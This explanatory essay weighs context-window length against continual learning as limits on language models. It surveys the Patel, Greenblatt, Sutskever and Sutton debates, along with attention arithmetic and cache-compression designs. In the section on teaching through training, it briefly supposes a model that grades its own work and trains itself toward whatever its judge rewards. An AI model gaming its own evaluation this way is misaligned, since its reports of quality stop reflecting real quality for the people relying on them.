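# Context length or continual learning: which limits language models more?

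## What are context and weights, and what would make one of them the bottleneck?

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. After enough training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. It uses information from two places, its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The context is the text available to the model in the current session: the user's request, any documents provided with it, and whatever the model has written so far. The context has a maximum size and empties when the session ends.

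Researchers disagree about which of these limits the models more. Some want much longer contexts, or contexts that take less computation to process. Others think a model needs to keep learning after its release, as an employee does in a new job. Still others doubt that either is the main constraint. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and experiments can help with it, but much of it arises because people use the terms "continual learning" and "bottleneck" to mean different things.

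### How a model reads and how it learns

Models handle text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The research group Epoch AI puts the first Harry Potter novel at around 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a window of one million tokens, enough for about ten copies of the novel. Many models start to do a task poorly long before the window is full, so a model's effective context, the length up to which it still does a given task well, can be shorter than the advertised window.

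Attention connects the tokens in a context. For every token, the model computes a key, which is roughly a label for the information the token carries, and a value, which is the content it can pass on. When the model processes the next token, it compares that token with the keys of all the earlier ones to work out how relevant each is, then blends their values in proportion to their relevance. This lets the model connect the word "it" on page forty of a contract to the name of a supplier on page one. The model stores the keys and values in the chip's memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, which is one reason long contexts are expensive to run.

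A model can learn something new from its context alone. If the prompt contains three invoices in a firm's house style, the model will probably write a fourth in the same style. This is in-context learning, which *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes as adaptation from a few demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The paper also points out that several tasks in one prompt can help or disturb each other, so old and new material can interfere with each other without any retraining.

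Fine-tuning changes the weights. An engineer collects examples of the desired behaviour, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly measures how far the model's output is from them and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The engineer can then discard the examples, because their effect is now in the weights. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so training on something new can damage earlier abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

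### Where an invoicing rule goes

Suppose a clerk tells a model, "We date every invoice to the last Friday of the month, except for hospitals, which get the delivery date." The software splits the sentence into about twenty-five tokens, and the model computes keys and values for them and stores these in the KV cache. When the clerk then asks for an invoice to a bakery, the model uses attention to retrieve the rule from the cache and dates the invoice correctly. None of this changes the weights.

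By the afternoon the conversation may have filled the window. Many products then use compaction, which replaces the full context with a shorter summary. If the summary includes the last Friday but leaves out the hospitals, the model loses the exception even though the session is still open.

When the clerk closes the session in the evening, the server frees the memory that held the cache. A transcript may survive on disk, and if the clerk reopens the old conversation, the software can feed the text through the model again. But a new session on Tuesday starts without that text, so the model will date invoices the way most firms do. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes the same loss. While co-writing an essay with a model, Patel rewrote its bad paragraphs until, partway through the session, its suggestions became good. When the session ended, the model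 lost what it had picked up about Patel's style.

To make the rule last, the software can save a note and paste it into the context every morning, or an engineer can fine-tune the model on correctly dated invoices. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tries to have the model do this itself, by training it to write instructions for updating its own weights from what it has just read. The training rewards the model for taking in the new text and penalizes it for forgetting earlier texts.

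*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares how these places store information. Weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. External memory, such as the file with the clerk's note, takes few resources to update, but the system has to find the right entry each time. The context is the fastest to use but is lost soonest. The survey concludes that the three complement each other. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) comes to a similar view and proposes using context and stored memories for quick adaptation, and occasional, careful weight updates for whatever proves worth keeping.

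*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short post, argues that retraining a model every month on records of its work would not do the same job. In the post's terms, retraining improves the "world model", the model's general picture of how things go, while the "world state", the particulars of the present situation, exists only in the KV cache. A model retrained on thousands of firms' invoices might be better at invoicing and still have no record of which of Monday's invoices are unsent. "Only" is too strong for a system that also keeps notes, since notes can hold the world state too, but the distinction is real.

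### Two definitions of continual learning

In the older, narrower sense, continual learning means training a network's weights on one task after another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes the traditional problem as how to learn task B without forgetting task A. Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most of that work: learning happens in a dedicated training stage before release, the weights carry the result, and the updates come from gradient-based optimisation (the nudging described above) on data that someone supplies. They attribute all three to the setting in which the field developed and consider none essential to the goal.

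The broad sense keeps the goal and drops the mechanism. A system learns continually if experience after training makes it lastingly more competent, however that comes about. Epoch AI adopts this version openly, while noting that some definitions require the weights to change. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from sequences of professional assignments, has a formula that covers both:

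(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures), e for the experience it can learn from, and U for the update procedure. Continual learning in the narrow sense requires a change in θ, but in the broad sense a change in s is enough. If the weights are frozen, U returns (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). The clerk's saved note changes s, fine-tuning changes θ, and an ordinary chat leaves both unchanged after it closes.

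*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines learning by behaviour. It compares a stateful system, which can draw on the history of earlier tasks and its scores on them, with the same system run stateless, without that history. The gain from learning is the stateful score minus the stateless score on the same task. The system can carry the history by any means, including a single continuous conversation, so the learning only has to last as long as the test. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a system answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database, and a model that keeps all forty in its context can count as learning even if it retains nothing the next day.

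Changes to the weights do not always last, either. In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it processes an input. One such method compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* resets those weights before the next input. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only if the changes persist. Hou and colleagues argue that when people maintain a file of rules by hand, the system's behaviour improves but a person did the learning. By that standard, it matters whether the clerk wrote the note about hospitals or the model wrote it after a correction.

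The broad sense of continual learning is more useful for comparing context with weights, because the narrow sense excludes context of any length by definition. We can call the narrow sense weight-based continual learning.

Much of the public argument is about whether a model that adapts in context, with its weights fixed, is learning. The speakers in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* differ on this, though none of them disputes what the software does. The interviewer suggests to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), that today's assistants do learn, because they form memories of their users and adapt in context. Sutton answers, "Their weights never change." His co-founder Khurram Javed grants that more context changes a model's state, and that the model has learned in training how to respond to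 a changed state, but he still considers the model itself unchanged.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued that coding had advanced so fast because a codebase is a ready-made memory outside the model, which most jobs lack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, replied that, if so, the model had read the codebase into its context and thereby acquired what a new employee needs six months to learn. He also listed longer contexts among the ways to achieve continual learning, though Sutton's use of that term would exclude them.

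The dispute between Patel and Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, is less about the meaning of words. Patel complains that models do not improve over months as a person does. Lambert answers that systems built around language models will of course learn continually, though not like humans, and calls this a systems problem that more context and better memory features will solve. They apply different standards, but they also disagree on a factual question, which is whether text in a context can convey what a person learns from practice. Patel doubts that it can, except in fields such as software, where most of what matters is already written down.

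### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the limit that would raise performance most if it were relaxed while the other limits stayed fixed. A model's bottleneck therefore depends on the task or mix of tasks.

A hypothetical accounting firm uses a model with a one-million-token context window for three jobs. The first is an annual audit, which requires finding contradictions across three million tokens of contracts and ledgers. The second is weekly invoicing, done in sessions of about 20,000 tokens, in which a manager keeps correcting the same mistakes. The third is answering unrelated tax questions, each of which fits on two pages. The model gets many of these wrong because it reasons badly. The scores below are invented.

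| Job | Score now | With a longer window | With lasting learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 55 | 85 | 60 |
| Weekly invoicing | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Tax questions | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The context window is the bottleneck for the audit, and the lack of lasting learning is the bottleneck for the invoicing. Only better reasoning would help with the tax questions. The bottleneck for the firm as a whole depends on how it weighs the three jobs. If they count equally, a longer window adds 10 points to the average and lasting learning adds nearly 12. If the audit makes up 60 per cent of the work and the other jobs 20 per cent each, a longer window adds 18 points and lasting learning adds 9.

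Fifty of the invoicing sessions total a million tokens, which the firm's model could already hold in context. The manager's corrections are lost mainly because the context is emptied every week, rather than because of its size. If the software carried each session over into the next, the corrections would survive the year with no change to the weights, provided the model could still use them well at that length. The definition also leaves open how large a change to consider. Tripling a window and adding a durable memory can't be measured on the same scale, so anyone who claims that one limit matters more should specify which change they mean and what it would cost.

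Real models show the same dependence on the task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Methods that rewrite the prompt made the largest gains on facts that had changed on Wikipedia, but did poorly at predicting from companies' annual filings whether their shares would rise in later years. Methods that train the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier outputs showed roughly the opposite pattern. The ranking may well differ for larger models, but the finding that the best method depends on the kind of change in the world is more robust.

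### Benchmarks, work and general intelligence

Even with the task settled, "continual learning is the bottleneck" can mean that the lack of continual learning slows progress on benchmarks, limits how useful models are at work, or keeps current models from reaching human-level generality, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

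Most benchmarks are built in a way that makes lasting learning barely affect the score. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that general tests such as GAIA present and score each problem independently. A system that forgets everything between problems therefore loses no points, while one whose context window is too short may lose many. Measuring the effect of missing experience requires a sequence of related tasks designed for that purpose, like that of Asawa and colleagues. Rapid progress on ordinary benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that lasting learning doesn't matter in office work.

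The claim about work has more support. Epoch AI counts the inability to keep learning after release among the biggest obstacles to real-world usefulness, and Patel still hires people for editing that a model can technically do. Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells such models, thinks present methods are enough for trillions of dollars of revenue, and says unfamiliarity with a codebase is not one of the main complaints about its coding tool. These positions are compatible, because a technology can earn a great deal and still be much less useful than it would be if it improved on the job.

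Opinions diverge most on generality. Hou and colleagues call continual learning an unavoidable part of the path to AGI. Lambert thinks a form of AGI already exists, and denies that a model must be able to replace a human worker to qualify. Amodei calls in-context learning "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with human learning on the job, but suspects that, combined with the broad knowledge from training, it may be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center". Some of this disagreement is again about definitions. Sutton considers learning a central part of what a mind is, so by that standard a model with frozen weights falls short however well it scores. If AGI means being able to do an expert's work, the claim that it requires continual learning becomes a prediction that could turn out wrong, and neither Patel's trouble with transcripts nor Anthropic's revenue is a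 strong test of it.

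## Why is learning on the job said to be the missing ability?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own show. The tools rewrote automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post and helped draft essays. These are short jobs with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the models five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't get better as he kept using them.

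His argument has four premises. People are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. Users can't teach a model that way because they can only communicate with it through text. Text, especially a summary, loses much of what practice teaches. And there is no obvious way to add continuous learning to the kind of model now in use.

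Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. He thought models would have taken over many tasks, but that an employee also has to keep learning how a particular firm and boss want those tasks done. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who thought that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Neither estimate is based on a published calculation.

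### How much of a worker's value comes from practice

In a comment under the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought that something other than learning on the job was the limit for most useful tasks. He said that in software engineering, models working alone could not match people who had three hours for the job, usually because the models were bad agents or simply confused. Someone new to a project can't gain much experience of it in three hours, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the gap. Greenblatt allowed that learning might well be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks.

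The three-hour figure is for models from mid-2025, and current ones finish much longer jobs. If anything, this supports Patel's argument, because as models make fewer general errors, a larger share of their remaining failures may come from missing information about a particular workplace.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel mixed support that October. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *Andrej Karpathy*, he listed the reasons nobody would yet use an AI agent as an intern. Agents weren't intelligent enough, used computers poorly, and "don't have continual learning". Willison, a programmer, added that coding agents were already very good without it, but Karpathy's own experience with them was worse. On nanochat, a project whose code he had arranged unusually, the agents kept misreading the code because they expected the conventions common on the internet.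 A human newcomer might have made the same mistake at first, but would probably have stopped making it within the week.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the comparison makes people look better than they are. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, on his blog thezvi, he points out that many employees earn their firm nothing for years. An American doctor, for example, needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that runs at a loss. Patel's hundred hours are little next to that, and few firms have put anything like that effort into preparing a model for one role, with its own training and software tools and a rule for passing unfamiliar cases to a supervisor.

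Part of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Greenblatt notes that many people count the speed of learning as part of intelligence, in which case Patel's contrast between the two partly disappears. A firm could test the rest by giving the same assignments to a model, a new hire and someone six months into the job. If the model does as well as the new hire but worse than the experienced worker, missing experience is a plausible cause. If it does worse than the new hire, Greenblatt is probably right about that job.

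### Teaching through text and teaching through training

Users can also teach a model by fine-tuning it, so the claim that they can teach it only through text is not literally true. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power because it adds small trainable layers to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each set of added layers takes about as much memory as a short phone video, and Google lets business customers use the method on its Gemini models. The article compares the layers to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

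Patel objects that fine-tuning requires somebody to build a training set-up for every subtask, whereas his human editors noticed for themselves what pleased the audience and what excited him.

Greenblatt thinks the difference is one of degree. He suspects that people learn at work much as a model does in reinforcement learning. They find out from a colleague or from the result itself whether something went well or badly, and they adjust. A model could train on the same signals, but at present it would learn less well because it is weaker in two areas. The first is self-verification, the ability to judge one's own work correctly even while training pushes towards whatever the judge rewards. A model that grades its own transcripts and slightly prefers short sentences will train itself to write choppy prose, which it will still grade highly. The second is sample efficiency, or how much a learner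 gains from each attempt. If Patel comments on ten transcripts a month and the method needs 2,000 graded attempts, the training will take more than sixteen years.

With invented numbers like these, a difference of degree matters as much to the person waiting as a difference of kind would. But both quantities can be measured, and Greenblatt says both are improving. He also guesses that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have fixed Patel's podcast tools, and that this only seemed impossible because no company sold it as an easy feature. Someone could test this guess with a few hundred edited transcripts and a blind comparison, but neither Greenblatt nor Patel reports having tried.

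### What gets lost in a summary

Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his comparison, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never held a saxophone. No student will be able to play Charlie Parker from the notes, however good they become, and Patel says users of language models are stuck with this method.

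His other example comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Patel and the agent would work out an optimisation together, but after compaction the agent would often undo it because the summary didn't include the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software.

Mowshowitz answers both. A user can give a model far more than a page of notes. The model can take in up to millions of tokens at once and use tools written for the purpose, and separate copies of it can handle separate steps. The user can also return the model to exactly the same earlier state and try again, which no music teacher can do with a student. A programmer would write the reason for the optimisation in a comment beside the code, where the agent would see it before deleting anything, though Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know whether that works yet. For Patel's writing style, he suggests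 starting each session with a collection of good examples.

The examples fail for different reasons. The explanation that the agent lost in compaction fits in one sentence. The model that co-wrote an essay with Patel picked up a style from the paragraphs he rewrote, so text did carry the lesson, though through examples rather than instructions. Only the saxophone example involves a skill that text may be unable to convey, and that skill is physical, unlike the office work that Patel's forecast is about. The premise therefore needs better examples. A lawyer's sense of which clause will annoy the other side may be one.

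On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert treats this as a systems problem, arguing that hardly anyone has given a model the full context of a job in a form it can use. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, his whole blog came to about 500,000 tokens, which would already have fit in the largest context windows. Lambert imagined a tool that held every post, tagged by topic and by how well it did with readers, and expected it to give useful advice on his writing. He had not built it, so in 2025 this was a prediction too. It also depends on the record containing what matters, and much of what Patel's editors noticed about his taste was never written down.

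A controlled comparison could settle much of this by giving copies of the same model six months of corrections on one job, either as a complete record, as a summary, or as training on the model's weights, and then comparing their gains on new assignments. If the complete record helps as much as training and the summary does not, the loss comes from compression, and more usable context would fix it. If the record and the summary both help much less than training, Patel is right that some skills have to be practised.

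### Methods that were not obvious in 2025

The fourth premise describes the current state of ideas, so a single discovery could make it false. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said it looked to him like a limitation that holds until somebody finds a trick, as happened when reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning produced models that could work through hard problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, described an incremental route in which a company fine-tunes a model on workplace data every week, and eventually every day, until a better method replaces this one.

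Patel soon suggested two ways models might gain this ability. According to Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a summary of a piece he wrote that October, a model might use fine-tuning as a tool to teach itself, with an outer loop of reinforcement learning that rewards it when this helps. He also noted that in-context learning had appeared without anyone designing it. If information could pass from one context window to the next, perhaps longer-lasting learning would appear in the same way.

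Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such proposals leave much unsolved. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from its experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and learn from it without overwriting earlier lessons. In his view, even the newest designs relied on people to supply neatly prepared data. A working system would refute Patel's premise, but the lack of one so far supports it only weakly.

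### Patel's revision of December 2025

Six months later, Patel turned from his own tools to what the AI companies were doing, in an essay reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026). The companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build environments in which models practiced using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel thought this contradicted the belief that human-like AI was close. He argued that the practice is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-like AI is not imminent if they won't.

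The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a company may expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell Excel skills until then. Teaching a skill once and copying it to every customer can also be cheaper than having each copy learn it separately, as Greenblatt had pointed out in June. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

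Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook case for deep learning and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides in its own way, another small task will come up next week, and nobody will build a training pipeline for every one. Human labour is valuable because an additional skill of this size takes almost no effort to teach. This version of the premise holds even for Mowshowitz's doctor, whose education takes a decade but who can learn a new hospital's forms in an afternoon.

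Patel also moderated other parts of his position. In June he had expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning was solved, though he thought a broken early version would come first. By December he expected progress to resemble that of in-context learning, which became famous with GPT-3 in 2020 and which researchers have been improving since. He thought rivals would copy the first success, and that the thousandth instance of an AI consultant would bring back fewer new lessons than the first. He also predicted that after real progress on continual learning he would find another ability missing. That brings him closer to Greenblatt, since it makes continual learning one limit among several.

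Patel (2026) still holds the core of the argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion from November 2026, he defends his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 but also maintains that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He considers it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can do all white-collar work.

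### Sutskever on poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that continual learning matters but sees a deeper problem. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they learn in one situation to others. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He likens models to a more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every existing contest problem and then generate more. Sutskever thinks this helps explain why a model can excel on hard tests and yet, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

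Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, since our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years of practice at them. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for them. He infers that people have a better learning method as well as a better start. Part of that method may be a value function, the reinforcement learning term for a running estimate of how well things are going. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that a turn was bad, without an examiner, and can drive after about ten hours. This is close to Greenblatt's self-verification. However, Sutskever regards the value function mainly as a way to learn faster, and poor generalisation as the more basic problem.

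If he is right, a model that remembered every correction for a year would still apply each one too narrowly, whether it kept them in its weights or in a very long context. His evidence is mostly analogy, and he declines to describe the learning principle he has in mind, citing commercial secrecy in the field. He also concedes that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the human example harder to copy. A fair test would teach people and models a skill that is new to both, count the examples each needs to reach the same standard, and then test both on a related task that neither has practised.

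### Sutton and Javed: a world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed hold the most radical position, which starts from what they call the big world hypothesis. When Javed gave a talk on the subject, Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, wrote that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best possible policy (what to do in every situation) or the exact value function, and must rely on approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world works badly in another, so the agent must keep revising its approximations as it moves around or its surroundings change. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed extend this argument to simulators, which are also far simpler than the world, and call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

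Sutton applied the hypothesis to employment in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. He argued that new employees become useful by learning the particulars of their own job, such as a client's preferences or a colleague's habits, and that no one could have taught them all of this beforehand. He thinks the hope behind large language models is to teach an agent everything in advance, so that it doesn't have to learn anything during its life.

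Patel and Sutton disagree about what to do about it. Patel thinks a language model is a sensible base on which to build learning from experience, but Sutton does not. He argues that a language model learns from records of what people said, whereas an agent at work finds out only what happens after it acts. To learn from that, it needs a goal, because without one no outcome counts as better than another. When Patel objected that models trained to solve olympiad problems do have a goal, Sutton replied that mathematics is calculation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be discovered. He also denies that anything in gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes a network generalise well. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton and Javed left the start-up Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak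 Lab. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed a thorough reworking. The company aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical answer to the objection that a bigger model makes the world relatively smaller. It treats the agent as a program running inside a universal computer that also runs its environment, and proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity. The agent is equivalent to one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states. The paper also defines interactivity, a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. On an artificial problem built around this measure, deep nonlinear networks, the broad family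 that includes language models, struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

The theorem proves that some limit always exists, but not that the limit matters for bookkeeping or video editing. The hypothesis also doesn't specify where learning should take place, so Sutton is making an additional claim when he says that in a continual learner new information "just goes into the weights". A model with fixed weights that reads its own growing record also adapts to the part of the world it encounters, as long as the record fits in its context and the model can use it. Researchers could test the practical version of the hypothesis by putting models of increasing size to work in one changing workplace, some with all learning switched off after release, some with a growing record, and some with regular weight updates. If the frozen models fall behind by less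 and less as they grow, the world of that job is small enough for a large model to handle without further learning. If the gap stays and the growing record closes it, Sutton and Javed are right that models need to keep learning but wrong that the learning has to happen in the weights.

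## What limits the length of a context window?

A growing record helps a model only if it fits in the context window, and long windows require a lot of computation and memory. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, Patel thought in July 2025 that going from two million tokens to a billion would be economically implausible without a breakthrough in architecture, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length. Several companies have since released models with new kinds of attention, so we can check his claim against published figures.

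### Comparing every token with every earlier one

In each layer of a model, every token gets a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant to the token. Attention then gives token i the output

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where the sums run over token i and all the tokens before it. The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when query and key match. The exponential makes a strong match count for much more than a weak one, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

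The tenth token needs ten comparisons and the thousandth needs a thousand, so reading n tokens takes n(n+1)/2 comparisons, or about half of n². Increasing the length of a text a hundredfold, from ten thousand tokens to a million, therefore increases the number of comparisons about ten-thousandfold, from about 50 million to about 500 billion.

The model's weights, by contrast, require the same amount of arithmetic for every token, and in short texts they account for most of the total. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which we can use to find the text length at which attention starts to require more arithmetic than the weights. The model has 80 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which run in parallel,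 and each head uses 128 numbers per query.

Hunyuan-A13B uses 13 billion weights for each token, and each weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which makes 26 billion operations per token. For each earlier token, one attention head needs about 256 operations to compute the match and another 256 to blend in the value, which comes to roughly 524,000 across 32 heads and 32 layers. Attention therefore takes as much arithmetic as the weights once a token has about 50,000 others before it. For an 80-layer model with 64 heads that uses all of its 70 billion weights for each token, the number is nearly the same, around 53,000. At a million tokens, attention in Hunyuan-A13B takes 20 times as much arithmetic as the weights, and at a billion it would take 20,000 times as much.

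### How much memory the cache takes

The KV cache grows only in proportion to the length, but it can run out of room sooner. Its size per token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. In Hunyuan-A13B, groups of four query heads share one set of keys and values, leaving 8 KV heads. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or 131 GB for a million tokens. With 80 layers instead of 32, it would take 0.33 MB per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens and 328 TB for a billion.

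A typical eight-chip server in 2025 has between 0.64 and 1.44 TB of fast memory, which must hold the model's weights as well as the cache. A single million-token conversation fits, but a few fill the machine, and a provider wants to serve many customers at once. Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 chips, has about 20 TB. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra system, which is much larger, would have about 147 TB, less than half of what the 80-layer model needs for a single billion-token context. The chips must also reread the whole cache for every token they generate, so ordinary attention would be slow at this length even with enough memory.

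### Storing less for each token

Hunyuan-A13B shares keys and values among query heads, a method called grouped-query attention, which cuts its cache to a quarter of the size. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further in 2024 with a method that stores one short vector per token and computes the keys and values of all heads from it. Storing each number in eight or four bits instead of sixteen shrinks the cache by another factor of two or four.

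*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, Pro and Flash, that also merge neighbouring tokens. In about half of their layers, every four tokens become one cache entry, a weighted blend whose weights the model learns to compute from the content. In the other layers, every 128 tokens become one entry. Each layer can also read the last 128 tokens unmerged, which preserves recent detail. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2 per cent of the size of an ordinary one with 8 KV heads and 16-bit numbers. At that length, Pro needs 10 per cent of the cache used by the company's previous model, V3.2, and 27 per cent of the arithmetic for each token it generates.

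V4-Flash's successor, from September 2026, saves memory by sharing the cache between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, a quarter of V4-Flash's. Only four of the model's 40 layers compute their own long-range cache, and the rest reuse one of those or have none. Three of the four merge tokens in pairs and the fourth keeps one entry per token, so the model stores two and a half entries per token, at 356 bytes each. The 80-layer model with ordinary attention needs almost 370 times as much memory per token.

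Another change is that the upper 20 layers get their long-range cache from the output of layer 20 instead of computing it from their own outputs. The model can therefore skip these layers for all but the last 128 tokens when it processes a prompt, which saves nearly half of the arithmetic.

DeepSeek reports little loss of quality from any of this, and calls the effect of four-bit storage marginal. In its comparison of models before the final training that turns them into assistants, V4-Flash scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, against 40.2 for the earlier V3.2. On the programming test BigCodeBench, however, V4-Flash scored 56.8 against 63.9 for V3.2. V4-Flash is also less than half the size of V3.2 and learned from different data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the compression.

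### Selecting which tokens to read

Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic by applying full attention to only a small part of the context. The difficulty is to find the right part without doing all the comparisons first. DeepSeek-V4 does it in four steps:

1. It merges every four tokens into one entry, as above, and gives each entry a second, smaller key just for searching.
2. For each new token, a component called the indexer compares small search queries with all of these keys, using four-bit numbers to make this cheap.
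3. The model picks the entries with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in Pro and 512 in Flash.
4. It runs full attention on those entries and on the last 128 tokens.

A million tokens make 250,000 entries, of which Pro reads about 0.4 per cent. The compute-heavy step no longer grows with the context, but the search and the cache still do, because any entry might become relevant later. If the indexer misses a relevant clause, full attention in that layer never reaches it.

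V4.1-Flash also narrows the search. In its upper half, the first indexer scores the whole context and selects up to 16,384 candidate positions, and the later indexers search only among those. The arithmetic per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention does without a growing cache. Suppose we drop the exponential from the formula and weight each value by the plain product of query and key. The output is then Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ, which we can regroup as q multiplied by Σⱼ kⱼvⱼᵀ, a d × d matrix that doesn't depend on the query. The model can keep this matrix as a running total, add each new token's contribution and discard its key and value. Every token then takes the same amount of computation, however many came before. The exponential prevents this regrouping, so ordinary attention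 has to keep every key and value.

However, the state can store only a limited amount. With the dimensions of Hunyuan-A13B, one layer's state would have 32 × 128 × 128 = 524,288 numbers, as many as that layer's ordinary cache holds for 256 tokens. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers can be perpendicular to one another, so with more than 128 keys, looking up one item also retrieves parts of others.

Newer versions use the state's space better. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first looks up what the state already holds under a new token's key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Older contents fade at rates that vary from row to row of the grid. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested it in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters in place of Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method with a single rate of fading per head. Scores rose by 2 to 6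 points in mathematics and 2 to 4 points in extracting information from text. Both methods are linear, so this comparison doesn't measure the remaining gap to full attention.

In practice, developers combine the two. The AliceAI model has three Kimi Delta layers for every layer of full attention, so a quarter of its layers can still look up any token exactly. In our 80-layer example, this ratio would cut the cache for a million tokens from 328 to 82 GB and the arithmetic of attention to about a quarter, but both would still grow with context length in the same way. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes another hybrid in use, which pairs linear layers with layers that see only a fixed number of recent tokens. Its memory use stays constant at any length, but it can keep information from older tokens only in the fixed-size state. According to the same paper,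 linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens.

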